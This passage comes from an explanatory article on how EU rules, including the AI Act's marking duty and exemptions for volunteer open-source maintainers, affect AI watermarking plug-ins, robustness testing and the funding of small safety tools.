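| Filters for sexual or violent pictures | Doesn't require them | Doesn't apply |
| Bias and robustness tests | Doesn't require them | Doesn't apply |

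Other parts of the AI Act set accuracy and robustness standards for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring. A company may need to test its systems to meet them, but it can choose its own tools, so the law doesn't keep any particular tool maintained.

The marking duty could still help watermarks indirectly, because it gives the operator of a text server a reason to ask vLLM's developers to add a watermark or to help maintain the existing plug-in.

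It also makes a silent failure more serious. A company that relied on the Stable Diffusion XL pipeline's default without installing the watermark package could unknowingly break the law, unless it tested its output or marked it some other way.

### Will the law drive volunteers away?

Volunteers may hear that a new EU regulation punishes insecure software and decide that a free project isn't worth the risk. Its exemptions address much of this worry, but few volunteers will read the regulation to learn about them. A short statement from GitHub or a foundation explaining who has duties and who doesn't would probably keep some maintainers from quitting needlessly.

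Maintainers are more likely to face extra work than fines. Manufacturers have to check the libraries they use, and the easiest way is to send the maintainer a list of questions. A popular project could receive hundreds of these lists. Maintainers outside the Act don't have to answer, and they could offer to do the work for a fee. The duty to share repairs helps maintainers, since companies that used to fix a library privately will have to offer them the fix. It won't be clear which effect is larger until the main duties have applied for some time.

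However, under the Act's introductory text, selling technical support for more than it costs to provide can count as commercial activity, which could give a volunteer all the legal duties of a manufacturer. Accepting donations without seeking a profit doesn't have this effect, and financial support from a manufacturer doesn't by itself make a project commercial. For a small safety tool, a grant or donation is therefore legally simpler than a support business, although the business might bring in money for longer.
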